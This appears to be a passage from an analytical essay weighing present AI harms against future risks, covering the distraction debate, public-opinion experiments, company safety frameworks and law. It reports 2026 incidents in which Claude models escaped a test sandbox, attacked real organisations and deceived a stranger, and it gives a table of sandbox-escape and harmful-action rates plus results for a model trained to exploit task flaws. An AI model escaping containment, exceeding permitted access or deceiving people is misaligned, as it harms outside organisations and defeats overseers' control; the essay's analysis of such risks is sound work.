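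"Mediocre" no longer describes the best models well. Brookings, the American policy institute, lists Marcus among researchers who think current methods need a return to symbolic reasoning, which works with explicit rules, to reach general intelligence. It cites long-term planning and reasoning as two of the limits behind such doubts. Both limits look less firm now that models have proved major theorems and worked alone for up to 34 hours in the hacking exercises. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* updates the argument by predicting that the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. Mythos 5 comes close to that description, since it could run a long intrusion but mistook the current year for a staged detail.

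### What companies choose to deploy

Marcus had signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which Gebru, Bender and two colleagues had co-written. The four objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), arguing that AI's harms are "real and present" and result from what people and corporations do when they deploy automated systems. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as agreeing with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic media, but rejecting its talk of imagined "powerful digital minds".

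This position has a practical advantage, because an inspector can examine a company's records but cannot examine systems that have not been built. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that even the meaning of "more powerful than GPT4" was unclear.

It also explains a surprising amount of the 2026 incidents. People left the internet connection open and decided how to train Mythos 5. Anthropic trained two versions of the model, one of which practised on impossible tasks and was rewarded only for accepting failure. Staff found the other version much more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now considers that decision a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad conduct. The four want companies to answer for choices like this. But to judge this one, an inspector would need to know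 how training shapes a model's behaviour, which people worried about future systems also study.

Bender has since moved further from the idea that "AI" is one thing that grows more powerful. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term refers to no coherent set of technologies, since people apply it to programs as different as chess engines, translators and protein-folding tools. If that is right, a forecast about "more capable AI" has no clear subject. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, also reject the middle position that some uses of such systems are responsible. The objection to grouping these technologies together works well against comparisons between a chess engine and a chatbot, but less well for models such as Claude, because a single general-purpose model can write essays, search the web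 and break into a company's network.

### Whether societies can absorb the damage

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations change slowly, which will limit how fast AI transforms society. In their view, some of the industry's harshest critics and its chief executives both wrongly assume that superintelligence would overcome these obstacles.

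*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet and opposes treating it as a separate species. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think neither safer models nor attempts to restrict access can be enough. They want a broad set of defences, including alignment, which means making a model act as people intend, and resilience, which they consider the most neglected.

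It matters little to a defence based on resilience whether a person's or a model's aim caused the harm. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package without anyone first determining whether a criminal or a confused model had uploaded it. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the package belonged to security companies checking new software, but one of those companies leaked its credentials in the process. Existing defences contained the damage but did not detect all of it. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in the July disclosure, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

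In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one. In an accumulative catastrophe, manipulation, security failures, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights reinforce one another and weaken institutions over time. Societies put up with each loss until a shock they could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. On this account, chatbots that spread falsehoods could contribute to a catastrophe even if no system ever had aims of its own.

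Researchers cannot easily tell whether small harms are accumulating or fading. People's opinions mostly return to where they were within months of a conversation with a chatbot. Written records can last longer, and the archives that developers use for training are losing independent publishers. If manipulation accumulates, it probably does so more in the material that people and models use than in individual minds. Researchers could then measure it in that material, but they might recognize a threshold for collapse only after a society had crossed it.

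### One problem or two

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, groups risks by cause rather than by whether they are present or future. It places deliberate manipulation under malicious use, along with cyberattacks. Its malfunctions category includes both ordinary unreliability, such as an invented citation, and loss of control, such as a system escaping its developers.

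Bengio's research gives a reason to treat current and future risks together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals in the world and would estimate how likely statements are to be true, instead of imitating or pleasing people. It could also vet the actions another system proposes. Training a model to please people may produce flattering falsehoods now and dangerous deception later, so avoiding that training could reduce both.

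Some remedies seem to apply to both current and future systems. Training a model to give up on an impossible task resembles training it to say "I don't know", and developers have a reason to avoid both. Anthropic's staff preferred the version of Mythos 5 that gave up less often, and a developer who looks only at accuracy scores will likewise prefer a model that guesses. When Anthropic later trained a copy on a wider range of such exercises, the copy's average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

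Other remedies don't carry over from one kind of risk to the other. Planted pages that agree with each other could mislead even a perfectly honest estimator with no goals, so it would need independent sources as much as any chatbot does. Developers can seal a test environment off from the internet, but not a chatbot that answers questions about the news, because it has to read the web. Publishing reliable material is the best remedy for a data void, but it would not have helped Mythos 5, which already had plenty of evidence that its surroundings were real.

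### Whether capability shrinks the present risk

Better models may not remove the problem of false answers, because incompetence is not its only cause. Models make fewer factual errors than they used to, and they reason very well where a program can check each step. But Oumi found that Google's summaries became more accurate while more of their correct answers lacked support from the linked pages. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the most persuasive models and instructions produced more false claims.

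The Claude incidents show no simple trend either. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were consistent with more advanced models responding better, though it cautioned against relying on three cases. In September, it published results for eight models in two simulated versions of the incidents. One was a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, and the other was a set of ordinary programming tasks that a model could not finish without probing the limits of its sandbox, the isolated environment it runs in.

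| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 behaved far worse in the hacking exercise than older and less capable models, and its successor behaved better without being less capable. Training therefore seems to matter more than capability. The percentages are uncertain because another model was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating that the situation was fake, which was true in these tests.

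An error by a more capable system can also have larger effects. A chatbot that misjudges a web page gives one wrong answer, but a model with tools may act on the same misjudgement for hours. People also rely more on better models, as Weidinger and colleagues warned, and give them more work. If the error rate halved while the number of tasks tripled, total errors would rise by half.

### What is still hypothetical

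In 2023, a critic could fairly call most talk of AI systems escaping human control speculation. By December 2026, models had broken out of a sealed test environment, attacked real organisations and invented people to deceive a stranger. These incidents do not establish that any system had aims of its own. In those it investigated, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt by the models to hide their actions. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) says that OpenAI's models also seem to have stayed focused on their assigned test.

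Bad training could make such attacks more likely in ordinary use. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, and none of its eight production models carried it out. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs. A developer could accidentally teach a model the same habit by using training tasks whose flaws reward cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced changes after the incidents, including monitors that halt a training or test run when a model probes its sandbox.

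AI that greatly speeds up its own development has also become a less remote prospect. METR, a group that evaluates advanced models, agrees with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Kapoor and colleagues report that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research, citing expert reviewers' firm rejection of papers the agents wrote. Both findings can be right, since a model may greatly speed up a laboratory's work even if it cannot produce good research alone.

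A system that persistently pursues its own aims against people's wishes is still hypothetical, as is an irreversible catastrophe. Confidence that nothing closer to them has happened depends heavily on what the companies detect, and Anthropic did not find a January intrusion until August. In September the company agreed to let METR independently examine the incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. If such a review found that a model had hidden its actions or pursued a goal nobody had given it, that would be much stronger evidence of future-system risk than anything in the incidents disclosed so far.

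## Whether concern about future systems crowds out present harms

Investigating models that attack outside systems takes money and expert time that could have gone into checking what chatbots tell their users. The distraction argument extends this point to the whole debate about AI, holding that talk of catastrophic future systems draws resources away from harms AI already causes, such as misinformation. The argument combines three empirical claims, one each about public attention, research money and legislators' time, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

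### The *Nature* editorial and the replies to it

*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a Nature editorial from June 2023, was an early statement of the argument. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to build it, which encourages investment in technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that this image lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, told the journal that the industry's open letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". Both reasons are more about power than attention, so either could hold even if the public worried about misinformation as much as before.

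Philosopher Huw Price and historian Matthew Connelly, who have both helped to lead Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, called it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once (*Nature and the Machines*, 2023). In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), Brauner and Chan also wanted both present harms and future risks discussed.

Price and Connelly's more serious charge was that the editors had ignored the consequences of being wrong. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The title of a later article, *Big bang, low bar*, sums up this principle. They suggested commercial aviation, with roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. In their view, nobody had come close to showing that the risk from AI was low enough to dismiss. The comparison is hard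 to apply because it isn't clear what would correspond to a single flight.

The argument about the consequences of error is a good reason to study future risks, but it doesn't show that studying them takes nothing from other work. The first objection is also stronger for individuals than for institutions. One person can easily worry about both propaganda and superintelligence, but a committee that spends an afternoon on one can't spend it on the other.

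Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the distraction argument out as formal premises. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation.
- It lets companies steer public debate towards the future.
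- It leads politicians to legislate for future AI.

The second premise is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI, for example, had grown almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. But they thought ChatGPT's success was the simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the worry about existential risk.

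The seven researchers concluded that the argument that concern about future systems crowds out present harms was largely unsupported, but conceded that some distraction was possible. For example, someone worried about present harms might want developers to clean biased and toxic text out of training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider that useless. One of the researchers worked at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so the group had some stake in the question.

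Another reply is that the two concerns overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing AI can make other existential risks worse, an idea close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe. If so, work against misinformation would also reduce those risks, though the paper doesn't estimate by how much.

### Public attention

Researchers have experimentally tested only one of the three claims, the one about public attention. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online studies with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. They recruited Americans for the first and third studies, and equal numbers of Americans and Britons for the second.

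Three groups of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about existential risks from AI, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

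The existential headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If such headlines distract people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed among people who read the existential headlines.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | June 2024 study |
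|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the fall in perceived impact in May supports the distraction argument, and it was not quite statistically significant after correction for testing many hypotheses. The June study was larger, and each participant rated every statement instead of one from each category. It found no fall, and its margin of error is consistent with a drop of at most about 0.2 points. Participants in June also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

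This is fairly strong evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people dismiss present harms soon afterwards. But it's a limited test of attention, because participants can rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas a newspaper has limited space on its front page. The control group had also lived through more than a year of headlines about AI doom before the first study began. If that coverage had already displaced other concerns, it would have affected every group, and comparing them would not have revealed the effect. Hoes put the conclusion more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

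A tougher test would be to ask people to divide a fixed sum of money, or a fixed amount of reading time, between present harms and risks from future systems. Counting news stories over several years would show whether coverage of one grew as coverage of the other shrank.

In later work on public opinion, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built around extinction have not produced sustained public engagement, and that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. They also tested messages on the public. Several of them work for organisations that want to mobilise people on AI, so they have a practical reason to find out what works. If messages about extinction don't hold people's attention, they are unlikely to draw much of it away from other subjects, though this study isn't a replication of Hoes and Gilardi's.

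*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, still describes the distraction question as contested. According to the review, Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but it doesn't show whether concern about future systems affects institutional agendas, funding and regulation. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

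### Research money

The evidence on research money is much thinner. Swoboda and colleagues point out that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding as concern about existential risk grew, and that searches for the subject held steady or rose. This shows that funding continued until at least 2023, but not how much those organisations would have received if that concern had not grown.

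Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on present harms and then adds $10 million for future risks. The share for present harms halves, although nobody has lost a grant. Whether the new programme crowded anything out depends on where the second $10 million would otherwise have gone. A donor who cares only about extinction would probably never have paid for research on misinformation, but some of the money might have gone there if it came from a general technology budget.

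Funders could help answer this by publishing rejected applications as well as accepted ones. Researchers could then compare foundations that started programmes on catastrophic AI risks with similar ones that didn't, and see whether grants for work on misinformation fell only in the first group.

### Persuasion in company safety rules

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI adopted its first in December 2023, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. That framework tracked four categories of risk, including persuasion. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

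| Document | Date | Treatment of persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, first version | December 2023 | One of four tracked categories |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | April 2025 | Removed |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 | September 2025 | Added, for severe harm |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | April 2026 | Kept for severe harm, but left out of the new lower level |
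| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Included, without defined levels of risk |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that many of them "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

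OpenAI did not specify which criteria persuasion fails. Measurability can hardly be one of them, since experiments have measured in some detail how much chatbots change opinions. Persuasion more likely fails on severity, because a false answer usually does a little harm to each of many people and rarely kills anyone. The effects also tend to fade within months, so they may not count as impossible to remedy.

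The decision drew objections from people on different sides of the debate. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or address it through its usage rules. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who worries about catastrophic AI, wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that this was the big change he was "definitely not okay with". He noted that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a research category, its label for risks that need more study before it can track them. His objection counts against the distraction argument, because someone preoccupied with future systems wanted the company to keep watching for persuasion.

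Google DeepMind's new threshold covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the threshold built on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. Google DeepMind (2026) later called the threshold exploratory and described experiments that measure people's attitudes before and after an exchange with a model. Some versions of the model had explicit instructions to steer people.

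Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework added earlier warning levels for harm that is significant but not severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, lists only two such levels, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for a model's stealth and awareness of its situation. Smaller-scale manipulation therefore has no threshold of its own.

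Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to the highest threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still applied the framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. Its later safety documents, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* and *Managing frontier AI risk*, mainly cover keeping models contained, aligned and monitored.

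OpenAI had meanwhile brought manipulation back in a separate document, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and defines it to include influence operations and election interference. The other three categories each have three levels of risk, but manipulation has none, and OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". When it released the document, OpenAI (2026) stressed that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

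OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release is a better defence against influence operations than testing it beforehand. This is partly right, because the reach of propaganda depends heavily on who distributes it, which no laboratory test of the model can reveal. But a test before release can show whether a model follows a system prompt telling it to misinform patients. Testing would also give the developer its only chance to act on problems with a downloadable model, which it can't monitor after release.

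None of these frameworks has a category for the false answers that most audits measure. A chatbot can repeat a planted page without any unusual ability to persuade and without anyone misusing the model directly. OpenAI notes that its other safety work covers less severe harms, so the company doesn't necessarily ignore the harms its framework leaves out.

The closest thing to an admission of trade-offs is a footnote in which OpenAI says it set a high bar for severity so that the most severe risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". Under that decision about priorities, persuasion was no longer included. The footnote doesn't show that OpenAI moved any staff or money from persuasion to other risks. Establishing that would require internal budgets and staffing records from before and after April 2025.

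### What the law covers

European rules cover manipulation more directly than American ones. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. OpenAI's governance document uses the same four headings, so the code is probably why OpenAI covers manipulation again.

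The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to elections, public debate and public health. Those risks don't depend on anyone intending to manipulate people, so the act is the better fit for a search summary that repeats a false claim by mistake. Google Search falls under the act, so its AI Overviews plausibly do too. It's less clear how far the act covers a chatbot that isn't part of a large platform or search engine.

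California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is about catastrophic risk. OpenAI's document applying the act uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Bad medical advice that harmed hundreds of people in separate conversations would be hard to count as one incident.

In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major proposals on frontier AI. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. That power suits a model that could help build a weapon better than one that sometimes repeats propaganda, since few regulators would block a whole model over false answers. One proposal, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That liability might cover some falsehoods,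 such as the false tip that a Claude model sent to Philadelphia police.

The American focus may be narrower because the US constitution protects a great deal of false speech. A law against misinformation therefore faces an obstacle that a law about biological weapons doesn't, and legislators might avoid legislating on misinformation even if nobody were worried about superintelligence.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a report from Britain's House of Lords, which warned that exaggerated fears about existential risk must not distract policymakers from nearer-term problems such as disinformation. The Lords considered catastrophe less likely but did not rule it out.

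California is the best-documented case of a legislature dealing with both present harms and future risks, and it did so in the same year. In 2024 it passed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues recount that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bills on fake content but vetoed the one on catastrophic risks, partly because it overlooked risks from smaller, specialised models. The state has since adopted its transparency act, so the veto is no longer evidence that politicians put present harms first.

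Swoboda and colleagues also cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which addressed bias and disinformation. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, along with its reporting rules for the most powerful models. That removed protections against both kinds of risk together, so it doesn't look like crowding out. Stronger evidence would be a committee dropping a misinformation bill that had enough support to pass, to make room for one on catastrophic AI. Such a case could show up in committee agendas and legislators' own accounts, but not in the text of a law.
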